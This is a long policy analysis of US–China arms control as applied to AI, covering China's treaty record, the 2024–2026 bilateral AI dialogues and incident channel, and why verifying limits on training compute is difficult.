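Wu also recounts an episode that might make any Chinese negotiator wary. Henry Kissinger, President Richard Nixon's national security adviser, favoured a modest agreement with Moscow, but critics at home wanted deeper disarmament. He suggested that Nixon offer a more ambitious plan first, and he added on-site inspections to it because he knew the Soviets would refuse them. The Soviets refused, and the two sides settled on the plan Kissinger had wanted.

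Wu doesn't see any of this as a reason to avoid arms control. He thinks the US-Soviet agreements were effective and broadly kept the world stable. He considers limiting an opponent's forces one of the ordinary purposes of arms control, and he expects China will find it hard to stay out entirely.

McGuire proposes widening the American lead in AI until China wants to negotiate. Wu's history gives this plan some support, because Moscow entered the talks of the early 1970s worried that an American breakthrough in missile defence would cancel out its own missiles. But Washington was worried too, about the growing number of Soviet missiles, so each side had something to trade. McGuire accepts that a China far behind in AI would have little leverage. A Chinese government that followed the PLA strategists' advice would try to catch up before it negotiated.

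### Whether China lacked a Cuban Missile Crisis

McGuire also attributes China's attitude to its leaders never having had an experience like the Cuban Missile Crisis. He argues that American and Soviet nuclear negotiations had produced nothing of substance before the crisis, and that it gave leaders on both sides a visceral sense of responsibility for preventing catastrophe. Mallaby told The Wire China that his friends in the Biden administration had made the same argument. They thought that people in China associated catastrophe with politics, as in Mao Zedong's Great Leap Forward and Cultural Revolution, and technology with the country's economic success.

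China has been through several nuclear crises. Wu lists American nuclear threats during the Korean War and during two confrontations over Taiwan in the 1950s, and a Soviet threat during the border conflict of 1969. That autumn, China's leaders dispersed from Beijing because they feared an attack.

China was the weaker side in all of these crises, so its leaders drew a different lesson from them than Washington and Moscow did. Each superpower feared that the other might panic and strike first, and a hotline or advance notice of a missile launch could ease that fear. China's leaders concluded that a country without nuclear weapons was open to blackmail, and in January 1955 they decided to build them. A country with a small arsenal then had to hide enough missiles to survive a first strike, so the openness that reassured the superpowers could make China less safe by helping an enemy find its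 missiles.

The argument also overstates the importance of the hotline and the test ban that followed in 1963. Wu says the test ban did not substantively restrict how the superpowers developed their arsenals. The first treaties that did came in 1972, ten years after the crisis, when the Soviet Union had roughly caught up in long-range missiles. Wu agrees with McGuire that the crisis, along with repeated false alarms from warning systems, helped push the two sides towards agreement. Even so, if AI followed the same course, a frightening incident might soon lead to a hotline between Washington and Beijing, but limits on frontier models could take much longer.

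### China's treaty record

The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which most countries regard as the foundation of nuclear order, opened for signature in 1968, but China did not join until 1992. For much of that time Beijing condemned the treaty as discriminatory because it let five countries, including China, keep nuclear weapons and forbade them to everyone else.

China has since joined many more agreements. In *China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era* (2025), a white paper from the State Council Information Office, the government says it has signed or ratified more than 20 multilateral treaties and strictly complies with them. By the end of 2024, China had received 701 on-site inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention, 508 of them at civilian industrial sites. According to the white paper, no other country has received more. China also signed the 1996 nuclear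 test ban even though it froze a large American advantage, but neither country has ratified it.

McGuire calls China's record of keeping its commitments poor, again without giving examples, though there are some. In the mid-1990s, after China had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, a Chinese state company sold Pakistan magnets for enriching uranium outside international inspection. The State Department has questioned whether China fully ended an old biological weapons programme. In February 2026 a senior American official accused China of a secret nuclear test in 2020. Beijing denied it, and the organisation that monitors the test ban said it had detected nothing consistent with a test. The inspections show that China will let foreigners into its factories under a treaty that binds everyone equally, but they don't settle the other accusations.

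Beijing has been much less willing to negotiate with Washington alone. Wu notes that China has never held bilateral arms control negotiations like those between the United States and the Soviet Union, and that it has been reluctant even to discuss transparency or launch notifications. The two governments held arms control talks in November 2023, but China suspended them the following July over American arms sales to Taiwan. The suspension fits China's standing position, described in the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Could China's New Nuclear Weapons Signal a New Era of Arms Control?*, that nuclear issues should not be separated from the wider relationship. China also refuses to consider cuts before the United States and Russia make them.

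Self-interest explains much of this. In 2021 Hiim and Trøan put China's stockpile in the low 200s, against about 3,800 American warheads and nearly 4,500 Russian ones, so almost any equal cap would have seemed either pointless or unfair to Beijing. They thought China might be more interested if Washington also discussed missile defence, which Chinese strategists consider the biggest threat to their ability to retaliate. China's own proposals also favour China. In 1994 it submitted a draft treaty against the first use of nuclear weapons, which would weaken the American promise to defend allies with nuclear weapons if necessary. With Russia, it drafted a ban on weapons in space, which would restrict a field in which the United States is ahead.

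China accepts some restraints outside treaties. In 1998, it and the United States declared that they would not target nuclear weapons at each other, and in September 2024 Beijing gave several countries advance notice of a long-range missile test over the Pacific. Like its 2015 promise on commercial hacking, these measures restricted China's conduct but not its capabilities. On this record, Beijing is more likely to accept a rule about how states use AI, especially one that applies to many countries, than a bilateral limit on the models it may train.

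### How Beijing explains its distrust

Chinese officials blame the United States for undermining arms control. In its 2025 white paper on the subject, China's government accuses "a certain country" of seeking absolute superiority and of undermining arms control by leaving agreements. The Jamestown Foundation, an American research group, says the country is the United States and that China's earlier arms control white papers, from 1995 and 2005, did not blame it so directly. The United States did leave the treaty on missile defences in 2002 and the one on intermediate-range missiles in 2019. It said it left the second because Russia was cheating, but Hiim and Trøan report that Chinese officials called this a pretext for deploying new missiles in Europe and Asia.

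China's main grievance on AI is the chip controls. The white paper borrows Sullivan's slogan to accuse a few countries with a "small yard with high fences" mentality of cutting supply chains and restricting developing countries' peaceful use of technology. Chinese diplomats raised the controls when the two governments met in Geneva in 2024 to discuss AI risk. Mallaby, who supported the controls in 2023, now thinks China could hardly avoid seeing them as aggression. He notes that they even bar people with American connections from advising on chip clusters.

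The PLA strategists were writing nine years before the controls, so the controls can't have created the distrust. But the controls do make it much easier for Beijing to see a limit on AI as another test ban, in which the leading country gets ahead and then asks everyone to stop. Sullivan had announced that the United States wanted the largest lead possible. McGuire instead takes the complaints as evidence that Beijing wants safety talks mainly to get American technology. Both explanations can be true, because a government can resent the controls and also use every meeting to try to get them lifted.

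### What China has proposed on AI

In 2021 China submitted a position paper on military AI to a United Nations forum on conventional weapons, asking all countries, especially the major powers, to develop and use military AI prudently and responsibly. The 2025 white paper repeats the request and adds that people must keep control of weapons and bear final responsibility for them. In it, China also pledges not to enter an AI arms race with anyone and states that it will modernise its forces with AI according to its own needs. These statements do not amount to arms control, because they set no limit on any capability and provide no means of verifying compliance.

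China made a broader offer on 26 July 2025, when Premier Li Qiang presented a Global AI Governance Action Plan at a conference in Shanghai and proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization. Xi promoted the organisation to Asia-Pacific leaders that autumn. Beijing says its approach would let every country share in the benefits of AI and have a say in the rules. On that reading, the plan is a sincere offer from a government that sees real dangers in AI and objects to a few rich countries deciding how to handle them.

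Dodge and Hochberg argue that China knows it is behind in advanced models and the hardware to run them, so it gains if everyone else slows down while it speeds up. They expect the new organisation to spread technology to China and its allies, delay American companies with regulation and compete with the British and American institutes that test frontier models. They say an AI model largely wrote the section containing the passages about the organisation, and that they edited it. Their reading may still be right, but they infer it from China's interests and give no evidence of what Chinese officials privately intended.

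The plan's contents don't show which of the two readings is right. Dodge and Hochberg describe its proposals as international cooperation, technology sharing and governance frameworks, which a government might want whether or not it was worried about AI. Removing what the white paper calls deliberately created "sci-tech barriers", as Beijing wants, would plainly help Chinese companies. UTS (2025), a commentary from the University of Technology Sydney, is similarly sceptical of the white paper's nuclear sections, arguing that Beijing is more interested in evening up deterrence with the United States than in arms control. The better test of sincerity is whether China would accept a rule that hindered its own developers.

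The plan helps explain why Dodge and Hochberg disagree with McGuire about whether Beijing wants arms control. They are partly describing different things. Beijing has been keen on international organisations and general principles that would widen its access to technology, but wary of limits on its own capabilities.

### Who worries about AI safety, and who decides

The best evidence of real concern comes from Chinese scientists and policy experts. In February 2025 a group of them launched the China AI Safety and Development Association, which they call China's counterpart to the AI safety institutes in Britain and the United States. Its leading figures include Andrew Yao, the only Chinese winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, and Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs. In *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, Singer, Elmgren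 and Guest (2025) drew on dozens of interviews and concluded that these experts appear genuinely worried about catastrophic risks. They also thought a speech by Xi suggested that the group might be influencing the leadership.

They were more cautious about the government. The association is a network of existing institutions, and its main job is to represent China abroad. Unlike the British and American institutes, it doesn't appear set up to test frontier models itself, although some of its members test them. Its leaders credibly claim official support, but their exact relationship with the state is unclear. Singer and colleagues think the government backed the association mostly because it wanted a role in global discussions, and that its immediate priority remained economic growth.

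In 2026 Mallaby spent eight days in four Chinese cities promoting a book about AI, and had roughly 30 conversations with researchers and people at technology companies. Many of them raised AI safety unprompted, which surprised him after what his friends in Washington had said. One company head said he wasn't sure how much longer his firm could keep publishing its models' weights. Mallaby concluded that the idea of a cultural divide over safety was wrong "or at least exaggerated".

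He doesn't claim to have surveyed Chinese decision-makers, and his publisher had arranged for him to meet people interested in a book about AI. His Chinese translator agreed that members of the elite were discussing safety, but warned him that the Communist Party had little willingness to do anything but accelerate AI development. Kelly, Beall and Elmgren (2026), three American researchers who visited Shanghai and Beijing that April, also came back encouraged. In *Ahead of Beijing*, they report finding a basis for structured dialogue about the risk of people losing control of AI. They had gone to argue for such a dialogue, and they spoke mostly with people at policy forums, including some officials.

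These conversations are good evidence that some people in China care about AI safety, but much weaker evidence of what Beijing would sign. *The Missing Resistance in China's AI Debate* (Wang, 2026) explains that experts may advise and companies may build, but the party-state decides what AI is for and what limits it must obey. Founders know the danger of seeming too independent, having seen Jack Ma, China's best-known technology entrepreneur, largely disappear from public view after he criticised financial regulators.

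Singer and colleagues note that Chinese academics often carry policy ideas to senior leaders, so the academics' current worries could later become official policy. But Wang argues that for Beijing, safety includes ideological control and the security of the regime, so Chinese and American negotiators could agree to make AI safe while having different dangers in mind. The two governments would have most in common on risks that threaten both, such as a terrorist using a model to build a biological weapon.

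## What US–China talks on AI have produced, 2024 to 2026

American and Chinese officials have sought agreement on AI since 2024. They have produced one sentence about nuclear weapons, a dialogue, plans for a channel to report AI incidents and, according to an American official, an understanding about military decisions. Neither country has accepted a limit on the models it may build.

### Geneva, May 2024

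Biden and Xi agreed in November 2023 that their governments should hold formal talks on AI. The first official US–China dialogue on the subject took place in Geneva in May 2024, according to *Challenges and Opportunities for US-China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (Camp and Bachman, 2025). Tarun Chhabra, who had answered questions about the new chip restrictions in 2022, led the American delegation with Seth Center, the State Department's acting envoy for emerging technology. Yang Tao, head of the foreign ministry's North America department, led China's.

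The Americans wanted to compare how the two governments assessed the risks of AI, and to complain about China's misuse of it. They had told reporters beforehand that technology controls were not negotiable. The Chinese delegation objected to those controls anyway, and argued that the United Nations should lead AI governance. The two sides issued no joint statement and took on no obligations.

By McGuire's account, the United States sent technical experts, while China sent diplomats who complained about chip controls. He may be oversimplifying a little, because the foreign ministry led the Chinese delegation but officials from science and industry agencies also took part. Sullivan accepts that the meeting produced no significant results, but says the two sides identified critical areas of risk that needed more work. He doesn't name those areas, so outsiders can't tell how much progress that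 was.

### The 2024 statement on nuclear weapons

Biden and Xi met again on 16 November 2024 in Lima, Peru, two months before Biden left office. They affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Sullivan calls this the two presidents' first substantive joint statement on the national security risks of AI, and says it took more than a year to negotiate.

The statement covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons. Either country could still use AI to detect incoming missiles, choose targets or recommend a launch, as long as a person made the final choice. If a faulty warning system gave a president ten minutes to respond to an attack that wasn't happening, a human would be in control, but the danger would be almost as great as if AI made the decision. Camp and Bachman say the leaders agreed to avoid giving AI control of nuclear weapons systems,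 which is somewhat broader than what they affirmed. The statement isn't a treaty, and it gave neither government a way to check on the other.

The agreement required nothing new of the United States, because the Pentagon had already announced in 2022 that it would keep a human involved in every step critical to a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. It may have been slightly awkward for China. Sullivan recalls that Russia had opposed similar language in multilateral bodies, so Beijing would visibly differ from Moscow by agreeing with Washington. Beijing also agreed only four months after suspending its nuclear arms control talks with the United States. Sullivan was in the White House at the time and has an interest in stressing how hard the agreement was to reach. Even so, his account suggests that Beijing will sometimes accept a small diplomatic disadvantage for an agreement on AI,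 at least when it doesn't have to give up any weapons or models.

The talks then lapsed. Trump returned to office in January 2025 and revoked Biden's main order on AI safety. His vice president, JD Vance, warned a summit in Paris that excessive regulation could paralyse the technology. When Camp and Bachman published their study for Sandia, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, that April, the new administration had not indicated whether it would continue the dialogue. Camp and Bachman recommended talks on military uses of AI and a meeting of the two presidents with AI at the top of the agenda.

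### Beijing, May 2026

That meeting took place a year later, when Trump went to Beijing on the first visit by an American president since 2017. The White House's list of results, *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026), omits AI. Under the deals it lists, China would buy 200 Boeing aircraft and at least $17 billion of American farm goods a year, and the two governments would set up a Board of Trade and a Board of Investment.

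The news about AI came from China. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that a foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, was asked about AI at a daily briefing on 19 May. He said the two presidents had had constructive exchanges on the subject and had agreed that their governments would hold a dialogue. He gave no date, agenda or list of participants. Washington may have thought the agreement contained too little to announce, or may not have wanted to be seen bargaining over AI.

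Before the summit, public attention was on chips. An analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai describes a debate over whether Nvidia's head, Jensen Huang, would travel with Trump, because people expected his presence to signal something about export controls. In DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, specialists were unsure how much the new channels for consultation would achieve.

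*Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports that some former American officials said discussing AI safety would give Washington valuable insight into China's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. On this view, talks can be worthwhile even if China makes no promises or breaks the ones it makes. But Chinese officials would also learn about American AI, and the side that is ahead usually has more to hide.

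### New York and Washington, September 2026

Trade negotiators held the next round of talks on 20 September, when Bessent, the Treasury secretary, and Jamieson Greer, the US trade representative, met China's vice premier, He Lifeng, in New York. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) mentions AI in a single line at the end of an account of economic consultations. The US proposed a dialogue in which each government would notify the other of AI incidents that threatened national security. *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (Lonergan, 2026) reports that Bessent described the aim as "moving from opaque to more transparency" between the two leading AI powers.

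Bessent and He are much more senior than the officials who met in Geneva and can commit their governments to more. But their talks were mainly about tariffs, rare earths and market access. Discussing AI alongside these subjects makes it easier for either side to trade concessions on one subject for concessions on another. Chhabra's delegation had tried to prevent such trades in 2024 by refusing to discuss technology controls.

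Xi arrived in Washington three days later for a state visit. Each government then published its own account of what the presidents had agreed. The passages on AI are nearly identical in the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) and Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026).

| | American text | Chinese text |
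|---|---|---|
| Name | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Status | The two countries "established" it | The two sides "agree on the establishment" of it |
| Purpose | Exchange views on risks and benefits | Exchange views on risks and benefits |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Incidents | A bilateral communication channel for "SI incidents" | A bilateral communication channel for "AI incidents" |

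"Super intelligence" usually means a system far more capable than people, but Trump uses it as his name for AI in general. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reports that the White House said both leaders had agreed to adopt the term. Beijing's text kept the old term. The disagreement is trivial, but it shows how loosely the two governments had settled the details.

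Beijing's separate account of the presidents' conversation went further. Lonergan quotes passages in which the two countries "jointly prevent the misuse and abuse of AI" and AI "must be kept under human control". The White House's passage on the dialogue contains neither commitment. Both are general principles, like China's earlier proposals on AI.

The presidents announced no major breakthroughs, according to an Associated Press report carried by ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). The report quoted Wang Zichen, of a research institute in Beijing, who saw the working-level contacts as an effort to make stability between the two countries more durable. The two militaries also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible. The Chinese statement gave few details, but the memorandum could matter for military AI, since a commander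 who sees an unexplained move by an autonomous drone or ship would want to ask the other side about it.

American officials quickly set limits on the dialogue. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, wrote that it "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", Stan reports. Trump said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead.

### What an incident channel would have to settle

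Reporters compared the incident channel to the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963, but the hotline agreement was more detailed. Its annex specified the telegraph circuits, the cities they would run through and the equipment at each end. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, found it unclear which incidents would be serious enough to report through the AI channel and what each side would tell the other. Two months later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) added that nobody had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

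A better model might be the 1971 US–Soviet agreement on reducing the risk of nuclear war. Each side promised to notify the other immediately of any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that might involve a nuclear detonation and could start a war. Both sides knew roughly what they had to report, and a serious failure to report would probably have been discovered, because a nuclear explosion is hard to hide. But an AI company can lose control of a model inside its own data centre without anyone outside noticing, and even the government might not know unless the company told it.

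Some people on the Chinese side seem to want these details settled. Yuyuan Tantian, an account linked to China's state broadcaster, published *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary on what the November talks should cover. It cites people close to the Chinese negotiators, who said that time had been very short in September and that the two countries planned to take up specific problems in November. Under the agenda it sets out, the two sides would first agree on what counts as a major risk and which kinds of model behaviour amount to a serious loss of control. They would then decide which incidents to report, how quickly and with what information, and what to do if a government failed to report. China would also want other countries to have a say.

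This is commentary in state-linked media, and no Chinese official has publicly endorsed it. If Beijing did propose it, consequences for failing to report would go beyond anything in the September texts. They would oblige each government to disclose things it might prefer to hide, but would not restrict any model.

Even a well-designed channel works only if the other side answers. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the country, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. Chinese leaders have tended to grant or withhold communication in a crisis depending on the state of the relationship. Beijing has been least willing to talk in the kind of crisis where an AI channel would be most useful.

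### Shenzhen and the session due in November

The two governments had made a vague promise to hold another exchange by the end of November. At a briefing on 8 October, a reporter asked China's foreign ministry when the first meeting would be and whether senior officials would attend. The spokeswoman, Mao Ning, told the reporter to ask the department responsible, according to Wallstreetcn's *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行？*.

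*US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports a speech on 10 November in which Bessent said Trump and Xi would advance the dialogue when they met in Shenzhen the following week, at the summit of Asia-Pacific economies. He expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command, but warned that they should have no illusions about their differences.

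Those differences showed in Shenzhen on 19 November, when Trump told the assembled leaders that the United States opposed any global regulation that would control or stifle AI. Xi called on the two countries to coordinate to prevent security risks and keep the technology under human control. According to the Chinese foreign ministry's account in EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026), Trump also called for cooperation on super intelligence, but the account describes no specific safety mechanism. Trump, Xi and Russia's president, Vladimir Putin, also pledged a dialogue on nuclear risk but reached no new arms control agreement.

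The next day, back in the United States, Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes, as quoted in The News International's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans* (2026). He counted this among the major achievements of Trump's trip, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

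On paper, this goes much further than the 2024 statement, which covered only nuclear weapons. Taken literally, it might even be arms control. The Pentagon's policy requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which leaves room for weapons that select and attack targets by themselves. Navy ships already carry guns that can fire automatically at incoming missiles, because a sailor would be too slow. Requiring a person to take part in every military decision would seem to forbid firing them automatically.

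It is very unlikely that either president meant to give up such weapons. "Involved" could mean that a person approves each shot, or only that a person switched the weapon on. The only public source for what the presidents agreed appears to be the interview with Bessent, who is a finance minister rather than a defense official. Until the two governments publish an agreed text, the understanding is best read as a broader and even less precise version of the 2024 sentence.

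By early December, neither government had publicly reported holding the promised exchange. Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), an essay by Gilad Abiri on what the dialogue should discuss next, appeared on 24 November with a caption that still described the session as due that month. Officials may have met quietly, or they may have decided that the presidents' conversation in Shenzhen was enough. In either case, neither government had published a definition of an incident or a list of risks, and there was no public sign that the channel was working. Abiri suggested that the two sides next discuss what developers must do before they release a system, which is close to the exchange of testing practices that Bessent had said he expected.

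### Whether any of this counts as arms control

Lonergan, writing before Shenzhen, classed the September measures as confidence-building measures rather than arms control. She concluded that they would not restrain AI development in either country or change the balance of AI power between them, and that they had no means of verification or enforcement.

Her test gives the same result for the Geneva meeting, where the two sides talked, and for the Beijing summit, where they agreed to hold more talks. The statements on human control come closer to counting as arms control, because they concern how states may use a weapon, and arms control can restrict use as well as numbers. A binding promise never to let a machine decide on a nuclear launch would limit conduct even if it removed no missiles. But in 2024 the presidents affirmed the need for human control without making such a promise, and as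 far as anyone has disclosed, neither country had to change its plans or equipment afterwards.

Measures like these can still be useful. Lonergan points out that both governments see a trade-off between beating the other in AI and avoiding the dangers of the contest, above all where AI might affect decisions about nuclear weapons. A working channel could keep one side from mistaking a malfunction for an attack. Neither side would have to slow down to get that benefit, which is why Trump could accept the channel while rejecting rules.

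### What the agreements show about limits

These three years offer grounds for optimism. Beijing distrusts American proposals to reduce risk, but it accepted the sentence on nuclear weapons under Biden and a dialogue under Trump, both while Washington was restricting its access to chips. The contacts survived a change of president, a two-year gap and a trade war, and increasingly senior people conducted them. McGuire's claim that there was "no chance" of China responding to an arms control pitch in 2022 may still be correct, but it doesn't apply to every kind of agreement on AI, and McGuire doesn't say it does.

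Pessimists argue that these agreements were easy to reach because they required almost no concessions, and that the talks show only that the two countries can agree when neither gives anything up. The United States kept its lead and its export controls, while China kept its models, its weapons and its right to complain. Neither had to admit inspectors, delay a training run or report an accident. The incident channel is the only measure that might eventually require a concession, and the only one whose details the two governments left open.

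The pessimistic reading fits the texts better. But they are poor evidence that China would refuse a limit, because neither government is known to have proposed one in these talks. The most explicit refusals in 2026 came from Washington, where Trump was reluctant to add guardrails and his science adviser ruled out anything resembling global governance. Those refusals concerned worldwide rules, and a president could oppose such rules and still accept a deal with China alone. Xi called for rules and coordination but did not offer to restrict any Chinese model. Each government can blame the other for the lack of limits without having had to find out whether the other would accept them.

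The incident channel could provide a modest test of whether each government will share information against its own interest. If the two sides agreed on what counts as a serious incident, each would eventually have one it would rather not report, perhaps because the report would embarrass a leading company or reveal how capable its newest model was. Reporting it anyway would be some evidence of good faith. But silence would be hard to interpret, since the other side might never learn that there had been anything to report.

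## Why limits on AI are hard to verify

If a government might never learn of a rival's AI accident, it would have at least as much trouble learning that the rival had broken a limit. Verification is how one party to an agreement checks that another is keeping it. McGuire thinks nobody could verify a deal that constrained China's AI. In 2021, the year before the chip controls, a commission created by Congress reached a similar judgment about AI weapons.

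Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, and Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defense, led the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI). NSCAI's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Risks Associated with AI-Enabled Warfare*, a chapter of its final report, opposed a global ban on autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets by themselves. The commission argued that such weapons could comply with the laws of war if they were well designed and tested. It saw little evidence that America's competitors had equally rigorous procedures for theirs.

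Another reason given in the draft report, quoted in Klare's *AI Commission Warns of Escalatory Dangers* (2021), was that a ban would deprive the United States and its allies of useful weapons without restraining anyone else, because commitments from Russia or China "likely would be empty ones". The phrase remained in the version sent to the president and Congress, according to The Next Web's *National security commission led by ex-Google CEO urges US to ignore calls* (2021).

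The commission also called arms control for AI weapons "currently technically unverifiable". Two armed drones may look identical even if only one needs an operator's approval to fire. The difference is in the software, which the owner could change soon after an inspection.

Even so, the commission wanted the government to work on verification methods, because it thought binding limits would probably need effective ones. It recommended that the Pentagon and the Department of Energy develop ways to show other countries that an AI weapon worked as intended without revealing sensitive operational details. It also wanted the United States to seek pledges from Russia and China that only people would authorise the use of nuclear weapons. Nobody could verify such pledges, but the commission thought they might reduce the pressure on each country to automate its arsenal.

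Biden and Xi affirmed in 2024 that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both countries gave up little by doing so. Both want more capable AI models, so each would have a much stronger reason to cheat on a limit on those.

### Why an honest country might refuse inspectors

The commission's doubts about Chinese promises would matter less if the United States could check whether China was keeping them. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that fear of secret cheating cannot by itself explain why states so seldom limit their weapons, because a state can prove its compliance by letting the other side monitor it. With enough monitoring, even hostile governments can make a deal without trusting each other.

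Inspectors learn more than whether a state is complying. Someone who checks a military base for banned missiles also sees how the base is laid out and where it is weak. A workable deal has to give inspectors enough access to expose cheating, but not so much that their state gains a serious military advantage. Sometimes no level of access meets both conditions, and two governments may then fail to reach a deal even though each would prefer one to an arms race.

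Coe and Vaynman set this out in a mathematical model. One state can try to arm in secret and the other tries to catch it. In the simplest version, without inspectors, a deal can hold only if:

δ × [λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ δ × λ × G − k

Here k is the cost of a secret attempt to arm, λ is its chance of success in a given period, and τ is the other state's chance of detecting an attempt that has not yet succeeded. S is the value the two states save by avoiding an arms race or a war, G is how much better off the cheat would be with the new weapon than if it were caught and punished, and δ is how much the states value the future. The left side is the cheat's expected loss, and the right side is its expected gain.

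Suppose, using invented numbers, that δ is almost 1, the deal saves 10 units of value, and a secret attempt costs 1 and succeeds one time in ten. If success is worth 60, the deal can hold as long as the other state has at least a 44 per cent chance of detecting an attempt in progress. If success is worth 100, that chance has to be at least 89 per cent. At 120, even certain detection isn't enough, because the attempt might succeed before the other state can respond.

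American officials expected AI to transform military power. If leaders in both countries believe that, they will highly value a secret lead, so an agreement would work only if each side could detect the other's cheating early and almost every time. Inspections make cheating easier to detect, but they also weaken the inspected state's position if the deal collapses. The inspecting state may then be tempted to break the deal and exploit what it has learned.

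Coe and Vaynman found this trade-off in three very different periods. After the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq obstructed the most intrusive weapons inspections. Coe and Vaynman argue that Iraq did this because it believed the United States would use the information to help overthrow Saddam Hussein, not because it had something to hide. The inspections therefore never reassured the world, which contributed to the 2003 war.

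Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that might reveal its military weaknesses, while France insisted on inspections because it feared German rearmament. The most successful agreement of those years covered only large warships, which spies could count. Most Cold War agreements also covered weapons that each superpower could monitor without the other's help.

Vaynman's later book, *Enemies in Agreement* (2026), argues that a change of leader or social unrest can make arms control possible, according to a summary by New Books Network. But a new leader in Washington or Beijing would still have to decide how much to let the other side see.

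### Dual-use technology and the "dead zone"

AI is a dual-use technology, meaning it has both civilian and military uses. Ships, rockets and nuclear reactors are also dual-use, and governments have managed to limit the military forms of all three. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe compared 24 technologies that modern states have used to arm themselves. They assessed how easily an outsider can tell each technology's military uses from its civilian ones, and how widely the armed forces and the economy use it. Inspectors have to look more closely when the uses are harder to tell apart, and they will come across more unrelated secrets when the technology is more widespread.

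| | Military use is easy to recognise | Military use is hard to recognise |
|---|---|---|
| **Few uses** | Long-range ballistic missiles: few obstacles to an agreement | Nuclear technology: states need intrusive inspections but can tolerate them |
| **Many uses** | Warships and aircraft: states rely on their own intelligence or on restricted inspections | Drones, cyber weapons and space weapons: a "dead zone" with almost no agreements |

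The naval treaties of 1922 and 1930 worked without inspections because a battleship's heavy armour and huge guns were hard to disguise. Nuclear technology is much harder to judge from outside, since the same plant can enrich uranium for a power station or a bomb. But nuclear technology has few uses, so an inspector in a nuclear power station learns little about a country's tanks or aircraft.

In 1967 West German officials worried that the Soviet Union would use international nuclear inspections for industrial espionage. They also recognised that the Soviets would have less reason to attack if inspections satisfied them that West Germany was not secretly building a bomb.

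Vaynman and Volpe put AI in the dead zone. The same model can plan deliveries for a shop or an army, and an inspector might need access to its inner workings to find out which. Because AI is spreading through both the economy and the armed forces, that access might expose the secrets of many other products and weapons. They conclude that the obstacles to controlling military AI are insurmountable, and suggest that governments regulate how states use it instead. They concede that a government could then respond to a violation only after the damage is done.

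A chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) rejects proposals for an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. It instead proposes a "cartel" of leading states and companies to make military AI easier to recognise. Members might put digital watermarks in military systems, run them on special chips or keep them on separate networks.

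Missiles and space rockets offer a partial precedent for telling weapons apart from similar technology. American and Soviet nuclear missiles and space rockets at first used similar launch sites. By the 1970s the missiles were in hardened underground silos while the space rockets still stood above ground, so they could be told apart by satellite, although nobody had arranged this for the sake of arms control.

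The comparison is weak because a missile had to be in a silo to survive an attack, whereas a military AI system would work just as well without a watermark, so a country that wanted to cheat would leave it out. Vaynman and Volpe propose regular audits, but these bring back the problem of access. They also acknowledge that such a scheme could work only if the advantage from secret cheating were small and short-lived. McGuire expects a large lead in AI to be decisive, so he would be unlikely to accept that this condition holds.

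Their theory applies less well to a limit on all large training runs. The limit would be the same for a bank's model as for an army's, so inspectors wouldn't need to tell the two apart. They would need to distinguish large training runs from other work on the same chips, such as answering users' questions. That is difficult too, but frontier training, like uranium enrichment, needs specialised equipment that only a few factories make. Inspections could still expose secrets, since a large data centre may hold a company's most valuable models and perhaps some government work.

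### What inspectors would have to find

Suppose that the United States and China banned undeclared training runs above 10^26 operations (single steps of arithmetic). Biden's 2023 order on AI set the same threshold for reporting by American companies. The leading developers have almost certainly passed it since, so they would have to declare such runs under the ban, but they could still train new models.

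Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022, might manage roughly 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second in practice. At that rate, one chip performs about 3.1 × 10^21 operations in 90 days, so a run of 10^26 operations takes about 32,000 chips. A developer willing to wait a year would need only about 7,900. Chips three times as fast would reduce those numbers to about 10,700 and 2,600.

A secret data centre with 32,000 of these chips would be hard to hide. If each chip used about 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling and other equipment, the site would draw 45 megawatts, enough for more than 30,000 American homes. Spreading the training over a year would cut the draw to about 11 megawatts, which is not unusual for an ordinary data centre or a large factory. A developer could also split the year-long run among ten sites with 790 chips each, if the sites could train one model together efficiently.

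But a country may not need a secret building to cheat. If it had a million of these chips, all in data centres that inspectors know about, the 90-day run would use 3.2 per cent of them and the year-long run 0.8 per cent. Even if inspectors could account for 95 per cent of the country's computing, the remaining 5 per cent could hide either run.

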